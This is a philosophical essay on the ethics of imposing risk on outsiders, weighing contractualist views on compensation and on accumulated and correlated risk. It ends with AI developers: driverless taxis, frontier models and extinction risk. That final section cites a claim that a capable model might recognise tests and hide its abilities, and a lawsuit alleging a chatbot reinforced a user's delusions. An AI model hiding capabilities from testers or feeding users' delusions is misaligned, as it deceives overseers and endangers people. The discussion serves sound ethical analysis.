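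This reply seems to overlook the option of combining insurance with cash. Suppose each outsider values the insurance at $2, and it costs fifty cents to provide. A flat payment of $2.50 would persuade them to give it up, at a total cost of $25 million. But for $15 million, the airlines could provide the insurance plus $1 in cash, a package each outsider values at $3. Both the outsiders and the passengers have better prospects with this package, so ex ante contractualists can reject the flat payment. As long as outsiders value insurance at more than it costs, a package of insurance and cash can improve in this way on any flat payment big enough to tempt them.

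People tend to value insurance highly for some losses. A farmer who loses an arm needs a prosthesis and hired help, so a payout then would do him much more good than fifty cents does now. But people rarely insure themselves against pain or grief, perhaps because money is no more useful to them when they are suffering. An ex ante contractualist can therefore defend paying Jeb's medical bills and replacing his lost earnings, though perhaps not the full $500,000. Her reason would be that people in his position wanted this insurance beforehand, whereas Jeb would probably say the airline owes him money because he has lost an arm.

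Ex post contractualism can give Jeb's reason. Whoever loses an arm has the complaint against flying, and full compensation answers it. Nozick defines full compensation as leaving the victim no worse off than if the accident hadn't happened. The people who have to pay can object as well, so if compensation is too expensive we may have to give up the activity. Some acts also can't be justified by compensation. Endörfer considers a principle that would let people fire a revolver with five of six chambers loaded at someone's legs, provided they paid for any injuries. The targets could reject it however much they were paid, because of what it would allow others to do to them.

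Endörfer wants to defend something like Cai's compensation principle, under which we may impose a risk only if anyone it harms is guaranteed enough compensation to reasonably reduce the harm. Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, points out that many common risks are by-products of the institutions a society has chosen, although theories of social insurance tend to take those risks as given. If society chose the risk, it owes the victims help rather than offering it as charity. The principle requires less than full compensation, but it makes the guarantee a condition of imposing the risk.

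### Paying for the risk itself

Some philosophers think that people can owe money for imposing a risk even if it harms nobody. McCarthy (1996) argues in *Liability and Risk* that whether one person is liable to another, and for how much, depends centrally on the risk the first imposed on the second. However, Adar and Perry (2023) note in *Negligence Without Harm* that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury. A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody may have to pay a fine, but he doesn't normally owe the children damages.

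*Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (2005) defends McCarthy's theory against the charge that it conflicts with central features of the law. It also suggests that the usual approach makes liability depend too much on luck. Suppose 1,000 drivers each run a red light, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 million injury, and one hits someone. He owes $1 million and the others owe nothing, although all were equally careless. If people paid for the risk instead, each driver would owe $1,000.

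Courts sometimes depart from the usual approach when they can't tell who caused an injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could show whose gun it came from, and the Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable. One of them had probably done no harm but had created the same kind of risk as the other, though the case still involved a real injury.

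If drivers pay for risk, it matters who gets the money. If each of 1,000 drivers pays $1,000 to the pedestrian he endangered, the one who is injured gets only $1,000 for a $1 million injury, which is as callous as giving Jeb fifty cents. If the drivers pay into a common fund instead, it can give her the full $1 million. *Regarding a Risk‐Pooling System of compensation* (Song 2019) proposes an approach based on pooling. For ordinary driving, a government could collect the payments through a fuel tax. If a death is valued at $10 million, the average American driver's risk of killing a pedestrian comes to about 2.4 cents a mile.

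A fund like this charges each driver according to the risk he created and pays each victim according to her injury. But it pays nothing to people who were in danger and escaped injury, so if the drivers wronged them too, the fund does nothing about that wrong.

Hayenhjelm doubts that a promise of payment can justify imposing a risk. Replacing a stolen bicycle makes up for the loss but not for the theft. She thinks compensation can repair a wrong as well as a loss, but only if it expresses regret and an intention not to repeat the wrong. An airline that promises beforehand to pay for injuries can't express this, since it intends to go on flying. She cites the philosopher Peter Railton's objection that such compensation is merely a price for pursuing one's own ends, and imagines a bully who fully compensates his victim every time.

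Hayenhjelm's argument is a problem for anyone who believes, as McCarthy does, that every exposure infringes a right, and who hopes to justify the infringement by paying compensation. It is less of a problem for Kumar and Endörfer, who treat compensation as one of the conditions that make flying permissible, because an airline that meets all of those conditions has no wrong to regret. Hayenhjelm accepts that compensation can spread burdens more fairly. If everyone has agreed to a nuclear power station, for example, they can compensate the people who live beside it for bearing more of the danger.

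Hayenhjelm also points out that a careless risk-taker may commit two wrongs. Suppose a company saves money on safety by leaving a risk much higher than it needs to be, and a few people get hurt. It has harmed those few, but she thinks it has also wronged everyone it exposed to the excessive risk. The company could try to make amends to all of them for the exposure, separately from anything it pays for the injuries.

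### When there is nobody left to compensate

If the debris kills Jeb, no payment can make him as well off as he would have been. Money paid to his family compensates them, not him, for a loss. He might have wanted them to have it, just as other people buy life insurance, so he had a reason of his own to insist on such a payment. But he could only spend money he received before the accident, so the flat payment, which seemed callous when he had lost an arm, is the only compensation he could use himself.

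If a death is valued at $10 million, Jeb would get $10 for a one-in-a-million risk. An ex ante contractualist can say that this is enough, because Jeb's complaint is only about the risk. For an ex post contractualist, the complaint is about death, and $10 doesn't compensate for that. This is why Endörfer's appeal to compensation doesn't extend to deaths.

Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, explores the idea that some risks are wrong because nobody could repair the harm. She wants a principle that rules out large-scale risks like those that led to past catastrophes but still allows desirable progress. Under one version, it is wrong to risk a harm that is irreparable in principle because it would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing. Under another, it is wrong to risk a harm that people could repair in principle but that is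 too great to repair in practice.

Hayenhjelm stresses that people making decisions about risk often lack good evidence and may also be unsure what morality requires. A principle about repair could then be easier to apply than one that depends on probabilities. For example, an official may have no idea how likely a new pesticide is to wipe out a bee species, but she can be fairly sure that nobody could bring the species back.

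Every human death is irreparable too. If it were wrong to risk anything irreparable, it would be wrong to make toast, and the problem of paralysis would return. Hayenhjelm's wording avoids this because one person's death doesn't destroy a whole kind of thing. But for the same reason, her principle doesn't protect Jeb. The version about what people can repair in practice is more relevant to injuries, where the timing matters as well as the number. A city's hospitals might be able to treat a thousand people with severe burns over ten years, but not if a single explosion burned them all on the same night.

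## Risks that accumulate and risks that strike everyone together

The comparisons so far have mostly involved one decision and one level of risk for each person. But people also impose small risks repeatedly, and some risks threaten everyone at once. Both make it harder to say what each exposed person can complain about.

### The same neighbour every day

Suppose a plant releases a gas every day, and each release gives Maria, who lives next door, a one-in-a-million chance of death. If she has forty years left to live, each release shortens her expected life by about 21 minutes. Over a year, the expected loss adds up to more than five days, and her risk of death is about 1 in 2,700, well above the British limit of 1 in 10,000.

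Whether the plant can justify this to Maria depends partly on who benefits. Suppose each day's release lets the plant make a medicine that spares one patient discomfort as bad as losing an hour of life. If the same patient benefits every day, we reach the same answer whether we judge a single day or the whole year, because his gain and Maria's loss both grow 365 times. But if a different patient benefits each day, the answers differ. On any one day, the patient's hour outweighs Maria's 21 minutes, while over the year Maria loses five days and no patient gains more than an hour. The individualist restriction allows us to add up Maria's losses because they all fall on her.

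The ex ante method, which compares people's prospects beforehand, therefore permits each release but forbids the year of releases. The plant's manager might defend judging each day's release separately, on the grounds that by July the earlier releases have done Maria no harm and so add nothing to the danger she faces now. That is a good reason to ignore past risks but not future ones, so if the manager plans to release gas every day, Maria can object to the plan.

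If we instead add up all the risks that one agent imposes on Maria, the company could divide itself into 365 subsidiaries, each of which releases gas once a year. No subsidiary would expose her to more than a one-in-a-million risk, but she would be in as much danger as before.

### Who answers for traffic

A pedestrian's risk from traffic comes from many people, most of whom he never meets. Using the earlier American figures, we can judge a single mile of driving, one person's driving over a lifetime, or all road traffic. The first two rows below give the chance that a driver kills somebody, and the last gives each resident's chance of being killed.

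| What we judge | Risk | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| One average mile | 1 in 425 million | The driver, for that trip |
| 600,000 miles over fifty years | About 1 in 700 | The driver, for her habits |
| All traffic in a year | About 1 in 44,000 | Whoever makes the traffic rules |

A driver needs very little reason to drive one more mile. A 1 in 700 chance of killing someone is more serious, and it gives her a reason to maintain her brakes and avoid driving when she is tired. Even so, she adds almost nothing to the danger any particular pedestrian faces. He loses about eight hours of expected life a year to everyone's driving combined, so she can't answer for the whole loss. He can reasonably take this complaint to the government, because it can lower speed limits or build pavements.

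Oliver Wendell Holmes noticed a similar change in the law. He remarked that tort law grew out of "isolated, ungeneralized wrongs," while the courts of his day dealt mainly with railways, factories and similar businesses. Jotwell cites this remark in its review of Aaron James's 2017 article "The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk", which argues that a society can act unjustly by imposing risks systematically, even if no harm follows and nobody in particular is to blame. James explains this by a shared responsibility that he calls collective due care.

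James's idea is useful when every individual has a good defence. Imagine a town with a thousand small plants, each exposing the residents to a yearly risk of one in a million. Every owner can say that the risk from his plant is broadly acceptable, but each resident's total risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If we judge only the owners, nobody owes the residents an answer, but the council that licensed the plants owes them one if we judge the whole arrangement. Where no council exists, we could say that the owners together owe it to the residents to set a common limit.

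Contractualists have a reason to judge whole practices, since Scanlon's test applies to general principles. However, judging the whole also makes it harder to ignore the deaths. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, sets out the problem as a conflict between three attractive claims:

1. Saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches.
2. In a single choice, we should prevent enough headaches rather than remove a small enough risk of death.
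3. We may go on making such choices, even though we know that some of the small risks will eventually kill people.

Suppose we make the second kind of choice ten million times, each time leaving a different person with a one-in-a-million risk of death. We can expect ten deaths, and at least one is practically certain. Together, our choices have prevented headaches instead of deaths, which the first claim seems to forbid.

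An ex ante contractualist can restrict the first claim to people known to be in serious danger. An ex post contractualist, who gives a full complaint to anyone we can expect to die, will probably give up the third claim. She then has to say that each choice is permissible but the series isn't, and it is hard to say at which choice we should have stopped. Vishnu Sridharan published two articles on such risks in 2025, *The Composition of Risk* and *The Moral Evaluation of Repeated Risks*.

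### Eight billion small risks

Risks are correlated when they tend to strike many people together or not at all. Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment that gives each of the eight billion people now alive a one-in-a-million chance of death. In one version, the experiment scatters particles that kill anyone they hit, and each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. In the other, it either destroys the planet or does nothing.

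The table below shows the complaints if everyone has forty years left to live. It adds a case in which the experiment endangers only one person.

| People at risk | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies | Strongest complaint, ex ante | Strongest complaint, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Eight billion, independently | 8,000 | Practically 100% | 21 minutes | 40 years |
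| Eight billion, all together | 8,000 | 1 in a million | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |

If the risks are independent, between 7,700 and 8,300 people will almost certainly die. If they are fully correlated, either everyone dies or nobody does, and 8,000 is only the average.

A person's ex ante complaint is the same in every row because it depends only on that person's prospects. My chance of death doesn't change if eight billion other people face the same chance, or if they would all die with me.

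The last column uses Steuwer's ranking of people by how they fare in each outcome. With independent risks, even the 7,700th worst-off person is almost certain to die. With correlated risks, everyone from the worst-off person to the eight-billionth has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so no complaint is stronger than if the experiment endangered one person. Endörfer's two tests for foreseeable harm give different results for the correlated risks. Each person's risk is far greater than one in eight billion, which is enough for a full complaint on his first test. His second test isn't met, because it requires near certainty that there will be at least one victim, and the chance of that is only one in a million.

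Suppose the experiment's only benefit is an extra hour of life for one patient. An hour is more than 21 minutes, so under the ex ante method the laboratory may run both versions, including the one in which about 8,000 people will die. Under the ex post method it may not run the version with independent risks, but it may take a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. At $10 million per death, the safety official would value that risk at $80 billion and forbid it, and most people would agree with her.

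Her method also ignores some differences between risks, because it counts only expected deaths. It treats losing 8,000 people as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing everyone. Someone could prefer the correlated risk because it will probably kill nobody, or think it much worse because it could leave nobody alive. But at least her total grows with the number of people in danger.

### Stronger complaints about shared disasters

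A contractualist can say that it is worse for me to die in a disaster that kills everyone, because my children would die too and no one would be left to finish my work. These are personal reasons, so Scanlon's test allows them. But even if they made my death ten times as bad for me, my complaint about the experiment would still equal a loss of only three and a half hours of life, and the claim of a patient who gained a day would outweigh it. My complaint would also be no stronger if the planet held another billion strangers.

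Scanlon's test applies to principles, which helps more. If one laboratory may run such an experiment for one patient, so may others. Suppose they run a thousand a year in total, each for a different patient. Someone with forty years left would then face about a 4% chance of dying in a global disaster and would lose more than nine months of expected life. As with Maria, each person's losses add up, while the benefits go to different people. Each person could therefore reject a principle permitting these experiments unless the patients gained a good deal more. But this defence works only if there would be many experiments. If only one laboratory could ever run one, each person could again complain only of losing 21 minutes of expected life.

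### Curran's philanthropist

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates the problem with a philanthropist, Arthur, who must choose whom to help. He can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or he can fund research on preventing an AI-related catastrophe that would kill all hundred million people in a country. The research would halve the risk of that catastrophe, from one in a million to one in two million. This would save fifty lives on average, forty more than the treatment.

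On the ex ante method, Arthur must treat the patients, because each of them would lose forty years and each citizen would lose only about ten minutes in expectation. On the ex post method, the answer depends on whether the citizens' risks are independent. If they are, Arthur can expect about fifty avoidable deaths, so he should fund the research. If one event would kill all hundred million citizens, each citizen's complaint of death is discounted by 99.99995%, so he should treat the patients.

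Curran doesn't find it strange that the two versions differ. If the risks are independent, Arthur can tell the ten patients that saving them would mean letting fifty other people die. If they are correlated, he can't say this, because he is almost sure that saving the ten wouldn't lead to anyone else's death. In her view, an expected total matters only when it indicates what will probably happen.

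This is a fair account of what Arthur can say, but he could also tell the patients that the research has a one in two million chance of saving a hundred million people. They might not accept this as a reason to let them die, but it is true and about real people, and it isn't obviously a worse reason than fifty probable deaths.

Curran argues that the result is the same on "partially aggregative" theories, which let us add up complaints only if each is serious enough to be relevant to the complaint on the other side. On these theories, ten people's paralysis might outweigh one person's death, but no number of headaches could. She adapts a test from Alex Voorhoeve, on which my complaint is relevant to yours only if I would be allowed to avoid my harm instead of preventing yours. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a road, and if he crosses to help, there is a tiny chance that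 a car will kill him. Most people think he has to cross. If they are right, a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a near-certain death, so Arthur may not add up the hundred million complaints.

Harry endangers only himself, so his case leaves out what makes catastrophes troubling. Suppose crossing the road also carried a one-in-a-million chance of setting off an explosion that would kill him and a hundred million other people. His own risk is still tiny, so the test gives the same result. But crossing would now cause a hundred deaths on average to save one child, and it is much less clear that he has to do it.

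The result also changes if we check whether complaints are relevant before discounting them. Death is relevant to death, so Arthur could add up the hundred million complaints, discount the total and fund the research. Curran replies that this procedure would make ordinary risks impossible to justify. She imagines a flight path that would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk of death for the only inhabitant of a remote island. Inconvenience isn't relevant to death, so no number of passengers could justify the route, however small the islander's risk. This is a harsher form of Ashford's objection, because here we don't even expect anyone to die.

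### Volcanoes and programmes

Governments already spend money on disasters that probably won't happen. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city's ten million inhabitants. The government can either protect the city or save Donald, a patient elsewhere who will die without an expensive treatment. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, but each inhabitant's complaint amounts to only about a week of life. Contractualists of both kinds seem committed to saving Donald, and Curran admits this is hard to accept.

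Her main reply is that an ex post contractualist can judge a whole programme of protection. One project will probably save nobody, but a large enough number of projects will probably save someone. Suppose many cities each face the same independent risk of an eruption. Together, 6,000 projects would have a 95% chance of preventing at least one disaster. The victims' complaints are then nearly as strong as those of the 6,000 patients whom the government could have treated instead, and there would be far more victims than patients. A programme against floods would need fewer projects, because floods are more common.

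The reply works only in a limited range of cases. With 2,400 cities, the chance of saving anyone is 70%. Curran thinks such a programme could well be worthwhile, but in a strict one-to-one comparison, a 70% chance of death gives someone a weaker complaint than certain death does. So the government would have to treat the patients, even though it could expect about twelve million people to die as a result. She suggests allowing some aggregation here, which is more plausible than in Arthur's case because a 70% risk of death is surely relevant to certain death.

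She also notes that a useless project could "piggyback" on a justified programme. If 6,000 projects will probably save a city, a government could add another to protect a town from a volcano that can't erupt, and the enlarged programme would still probably save a city. We could exclude the useless project by asking what it adds. But each useful project adds a 0.05% chance of saving a city, so if we judged them by the same test, we would again choose Donald.

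Curran's other reply is that some protection reliably works and will prove useful if we wait long enough. Such protection is less help to people now alive. Even if the volcano had a 0.05% chance of erupting every year, the chance of an eruption over eighty years would be only about 4%.

### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

A contractualist could accept that complaints are only part of morality and add a separate reason to prevent enormous losses of life. Frick appeals to overall well-being when the numbers are large enough, and Steuwer allows exceptions to prevent catastrophes. If the additional reason takes probability into account, it can rule out the laboratory's experiment and justify protecting the city. It would also have to exclude small harms, because otherwise enough headaches could outweigh a life.

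Curran thinks we have to stop a train to save a man lying on the track, however many passengers will be late, and that we may also spend money on unlikely catastrophes. She isn't confident that any theory can fit both judgements, but says the conflict doesn't make either less attractive. A rule that adds up risks of death but ignores delays would fit both, but we would still need to explain why a one-in-a-million risk of death counts towards the total when it is less serious for each person than a day's headache.

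Who has a grievance against the laboratory depends on whether the additional reason is part of Scanlon's test. If it helps determine which principles people can reasonably reject, the laboratory breaks a principle that protects each of the eight billion, and on Kumar's account it wrongs all of them. If it lies outside the test, nobody has a complaint worth more than 21 minutes, though the laboratory still acts very wrongly, as Alma does when she depletes the world's resources.

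## AI developers and the people outside their contracts

AI developers have contracts with customers and users, but their systems can also kill people who are neither. Driverless cars are the easiest case to assess because we can compare them with the human drivers they replace. Nobody has comparable figures for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

### Pedestrians and driverless taxis

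Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. They were involved in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone were 95% rarer than with human drivers.

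This is the company's own comparison, but it uses crash reports that federal regulators require and a method that has passed peer review. The latest peer-reviewed paper covers 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's summary gives a 92% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. Insurance records show a similar reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars.

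The data cover only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out. The pedestrian figures count injuries rather than deaths, and Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough to compare deaths. At the American average of one pedestrian death per 425 million miles, human drivers would have had about a 53% chance of killing no pedestrians over the same distance. Still, it would be surprising if a 93% drop in injuries didn't bring a large drop in deaths. If deaths fell by the same proportion and every car drove this well, the average American's yearly risk of being killed as a pedestrian would fall from 1 in 44,000 to about 1 in 630,000.

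A pedestrian has little to complain about if a taxi company's driverless cars put him at less risk than the drivers they replace, even though he has no contract with the company.

### When the total falls but someone's risk rises

Average risk can fall while the risk to some people rises. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction area on one freeway, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a second freeway. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering areas where people were working.

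Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeways, so we can't use it to judge how much danger these workers were in. The DMV also didn't publish a comparison with human drivers, who crash into roadworks too. But suppose that in a city of a million people, driverless cars are much safer than human drivers for most residents and more dangerous for 10,000 road workers.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk of death to each of 990,000 other residents | Yearly risk to each of 10,000 road workers | Expected deaths a year |
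|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 20 in a million | 20 in a million | 20 |
| Driverless cars everywhere | 2 in a million | 50 in a million | 2.5 |
| Driverless cars except near roadworks | 2 in a million | 20 in a million | 2.2 |

If the city must choose between the first two arrangements, the safety official will choose driverless cars, which save more than 17 lives a year. An ex post contractualist will narrowly agree, because somebody is practically certain to die with human drivers and 92% likely to die with driverless ones. Under the ex ante method, the city would have to keep its human drivers and accept 17 more deaths a year, which is very hard to believe. The reason is that each worker, with forty years left to live, would lose about ten and a half hours of expected life under driverless cars, while each other resident would lose only about six under human drivers.

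The city can also choose the third arrangement, which gives the other residents the same protection without making the workers worse off, though it inconveniences passengers somewhat. The lower total is a good reason to have driverless cars, but it doesn't justify sending the cars through roadworks they can't yet recognise. The DMV's restriction was broader, covering whole freeways, but it left the cars on the city streets where the evidence for their safety is strongest.

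Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, argues that officials who aren't sure which moral theory is correct shouldn't decide whether a risk is acceptable by scoring each option under each theory, weighting the scores by their confidence in each theory, and adding them up. The theories may not share a common scale, and the total doesn't give the people affected a reason for the decision. The second objection is especially serious if the city owes each road worker a justification. A worker could give or accept "You can close the roadworks to these cars at little cost" as a reason, but not "your option scored 26 and the other scored 31."

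### Near misses and repeated mistakes

Waymo's spokesperson points out that the encounters in construction zones involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). That is relevant to how much anyone should pay, but it doesn't answer the DMV's objection to the danger itself. On Kumar's account, if the company exposed the workers to a risk it could easily have avoided, it wronged them even though nobody was hurt.

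Whether the company could have avoided the risk depends partly on what it knew. CBS News reported that similar incidents had occurred in the spring, and that in June the company had recalled nearly 3,900 cars and changed how they responded to roadworks. A first mistake may happen only because engineers can't foresee everything. After the first mistake, the company knows which people its cars endanger and needs a better reason to continue as before.

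Children getting off school buses are another such group. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes a federal inquiry opened in November 2026 into whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations under review happened after the company said the update was complete. In Austin, where the school district recorded 19 violations, one car drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

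One company's safety record also can't justify the risk from another company's cars. In October 2026, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing a California freeway at night. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) reports that the driver said the car was in self-driving mode. The dashboard video showed it braking and swerving after the man stepped into its path. A human driver might well have hit him too, so his death doesn't show that the software put him at greater risk. Waymo's figures describe different cars, so they can't be used to show that Tesla's software made him safer.

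### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) describe these relationships by asking, for any risk, who decides, who benefits and who is exposed. A taxi company decides how its cars drive, while its passengers both benefit and face the risk. A pedestrian who gains nothing from the service is only exposed. Economists use the term "negative externality" for a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. Douglas, Lacey and Howard note that people who benefit from a risk without facing it may be too willing to take it.

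They conclude that the company dominates other road users but not its passengers. Passengers have chosen to ride, and the company has to answer to them. Other road users can keep the cars off their streets only by campaigning for a ban, and only traffic law limits how the company makes its cars drive.

This seems too pessimistic about places with an active regulator. The DMV stopped the freeway rides and required the company to show that it had fixed the problem before resuming them, so the company's power there was not arbitrary. The three roles also overlap more than the example suggests. If the safety data are right, most pedestrians both benefit from the cars and are exposed to them. But a pedestrian who is safer because of a company could still object to being at its mercy.

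Chatbots can also endanger outsiders. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Her son had killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions, including a belief that his mother was plotting against him. The causes of such a killing are hard to separate. But when the son signed up, he couldn't accept any terms on his mother's behalf.

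If the allegations are true, other people who live with delusional users may have faced a similar danger without coming to harm. Nobody can say how large that danger was. There is no statistic comparable to deaths per mile, and we don't know how many of these users would have become violent anyway, or how many a chatbot has calmed down.

### The driver who asks first

The largest danger anyone attributes to AI is that it might kill everybody. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, introduces this danger with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back seat with two members of your family when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you say no.

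Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares this with the decision facing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about whether to release the model GPT-5. Both men hope to do something useful, and both would risk a disaster far worse than the benefit is good. He then lists three differences:

- We know the probability of a crash at the bridge, but nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model.
- Far more is at stake with AI, both in what it might do for people and in the eight billion lives it might end.
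- The driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked hardly anyone.

Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The third clearly does, but the second is less clear because the possible benefits grow along with the possible losses. If eight billion people each stood to save five minutes at a 1% risk of death, each would have the same complaint as a passenger in the taxi. The strength of that complaint depends on how much each person can expect to gain compared with what they might lose.

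Häggström dated his paper 6 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day. Humanity's survival doesn't settle whether the release was justified, just as the empty chamber doesn't justify the man who played Russian roulette on the sleeper. Survival may be some evidence that the risk was low, though nobody would have been left to observe extinction.

He cites the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, as a precedent. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A report found this very unlikely but recommended further work. We now know that it couldn't have happened, but on the evidence the physicists had, there was a small chance of killing everyone, and they went ahead. In the same way, Beth risked Adam's life when she fired what she thought might be a live round, although it was a blank.

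### Who has to show that the risk is small

Experts disagree enormously about how dangerous frontier models are, and this disagreement affects the verdict more than any disagreement between moral theories. Häggström puts the current risk of human extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages, and he cites an interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a range of 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has repeatedly dismissed such fears. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would cost each person with forty years left about 1.3 seconds of expected life, as much as a neighbour loses when somebody makes toast, while a 10% chance would take away four years.

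Häggström accepts that people can contest his estimate, but he argues that developers must convincingly show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doesn't think their tests can show this. Testers can't try every situation a model will be used in, and a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. The company also has to run the model internally to test it, which may already be dangerous.

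Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI, takes the opposite view in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023. To those who ask what gave the company the right to release its models, he replies that one could ask the same about the printing press, electric power and cars. He warns that excessive caution also harms people. In his view, the activists who blocked nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s made the world rely more on fossil fuels and so helped to cause climate change.

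These are good reasons not to demand proof that a technology is harmless, which nobody could provide. But they don't show that the public should have to prove it dangerous. The company has the model, chooses the tests and can afford to run them. If missing evidence counted in its favour, the company would have a reason not to look for any, like the plant owner who avoids finding out which neighbours have asthma. People could also learn from the printing press's early effects and respond to them, because it couldn't kill everyone at once.

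Regulators already place this burden on driverless taxi companies, at least after something goes wrong. Kelety quotes the DMV as saying that its restrictions will last until Waymo "demonstrates" that it has taken effective corrective action. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires less. The largest developers must report serious safety incidents and publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people in one incident, but they don't have to show that the risk is low before they release a model.

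### The price of a 2% risk

Someone who would accept a certain risk of extinction still has to say what they would accept it for. Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own "might be as high as 0.02." Häggström describes it somewhat differently, as the risk Aaronson would accept from continued AI development, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. On either reading, 2% is the risk Aaronson might accept for the whole enterprise.

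Häggström warns against applying the 2% figure to each new model. If GPT-5 may carry that risk, so may GPT-6 and every model from every other company. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. That chance is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, when extinction becomes more likely than survival. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases at 2% would require limiting the risk from each to about 1 in 1,730.

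The assumption that each release's risk is independent matters because the danger may depend mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether a common training method is safe. Surviving the first ten releases would then be a reason to worry less about the eleventh. But the risk could also rise if each model is more capable than the last. Either way, companies can't consider each release in isolation, just as the plant's manager, who plans to expose Maria to the gas all year, can't consider each day separately.

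A total risk of 2% would be large for each person. It is 200 times the yearly limit that British regulators set for members of the public, and someone with forty years left would lose almost ten months of expected life. Contractualists of both kinds can't dismiss this risk, though they could dismiss the one from the laboratory's experiment because each person stood to lose only 21 minutes.

Even so, a strict one-to-one comparison might allow the risk. Suppose a woman will soon die of a disease but would live another 40 years if cured. If rapid AI development gives her a 5% chance of a cure in time, she loses about two years of expected life if it is stopped. A 2% risk of extinction takes only a year and a half of expected life from even a child with 75 years left. The woman therefore has the strongest complaint, and the comparison would permit a 2% risk of killing everyone in order to give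 her that chance of a cure.

That conclusion is absurd, and partially aggregative theories can avoid it in this case. Losing ten months is serious enough to be relevant to losing two years, so on these theories billions of people who each lose ten months can outweigh one person who loses two years.

### Asking the public

Häggström argues that AI companies need collective consent with democratic legitimacy. He doesn't demand consent from each individual, because giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project. Collective consent would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed, and he thinks neither condition is met.

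An election would deal with part of the complaint about power, because the companies would no longer be deciding for everyone. But it isn't clear who should vote. The leading companies are mostly American, and Americans are about 4% of the people who would die in a global catastrophe. After a worldwide vote, the majority would still owe a justification to the people it outvoted, though it could at least point to a procedure that gave them a say.

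### Benefits to outsiders and protection from other dangers

Developers can say that outsiders also gain from their work, and Waymo offers the most evidence for this. In September 2026, it announced that at least 841 people had avoided injuries because of its cars, and it stressed the benefits to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. No one can name these people, because the figure is an estimate of how many more injury crashes human drivers would have had. But a pedestrian can see that his own prospects have improved without knowing whether he is one of them.

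The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a bolder argument of this kind in 2026. He compared building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to a dangerous operation on patients who will otherwise die. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and such an AI might greatly extend our lives. His argument is about each person's own prospects, so it doesn't require anyone to suffer for the sake of a larger total benefit.

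If the risk of extinction from AI is *p* and someone would otherwise live *L* more years, then to break even in expected years of life, she has to gain *pL*/(1 − *p*) years from AI if she survives.

| Risk of extinction | 10 years left | 40 years left | 75 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 months | 10 months | 1.5 years |
| 20% | 2.5 years | 10 years | 19 years |

Someone who expects AI to cure ageing may find even the bottom row acceptable, while someone who expects only better software will reject the top row. Old people also have much less to lose than children. A surgeon asks the patient first, and waits a year if that would make the operation much safer. So the relevant comparison is often with developing AI more slowly, rather than with never developing it.

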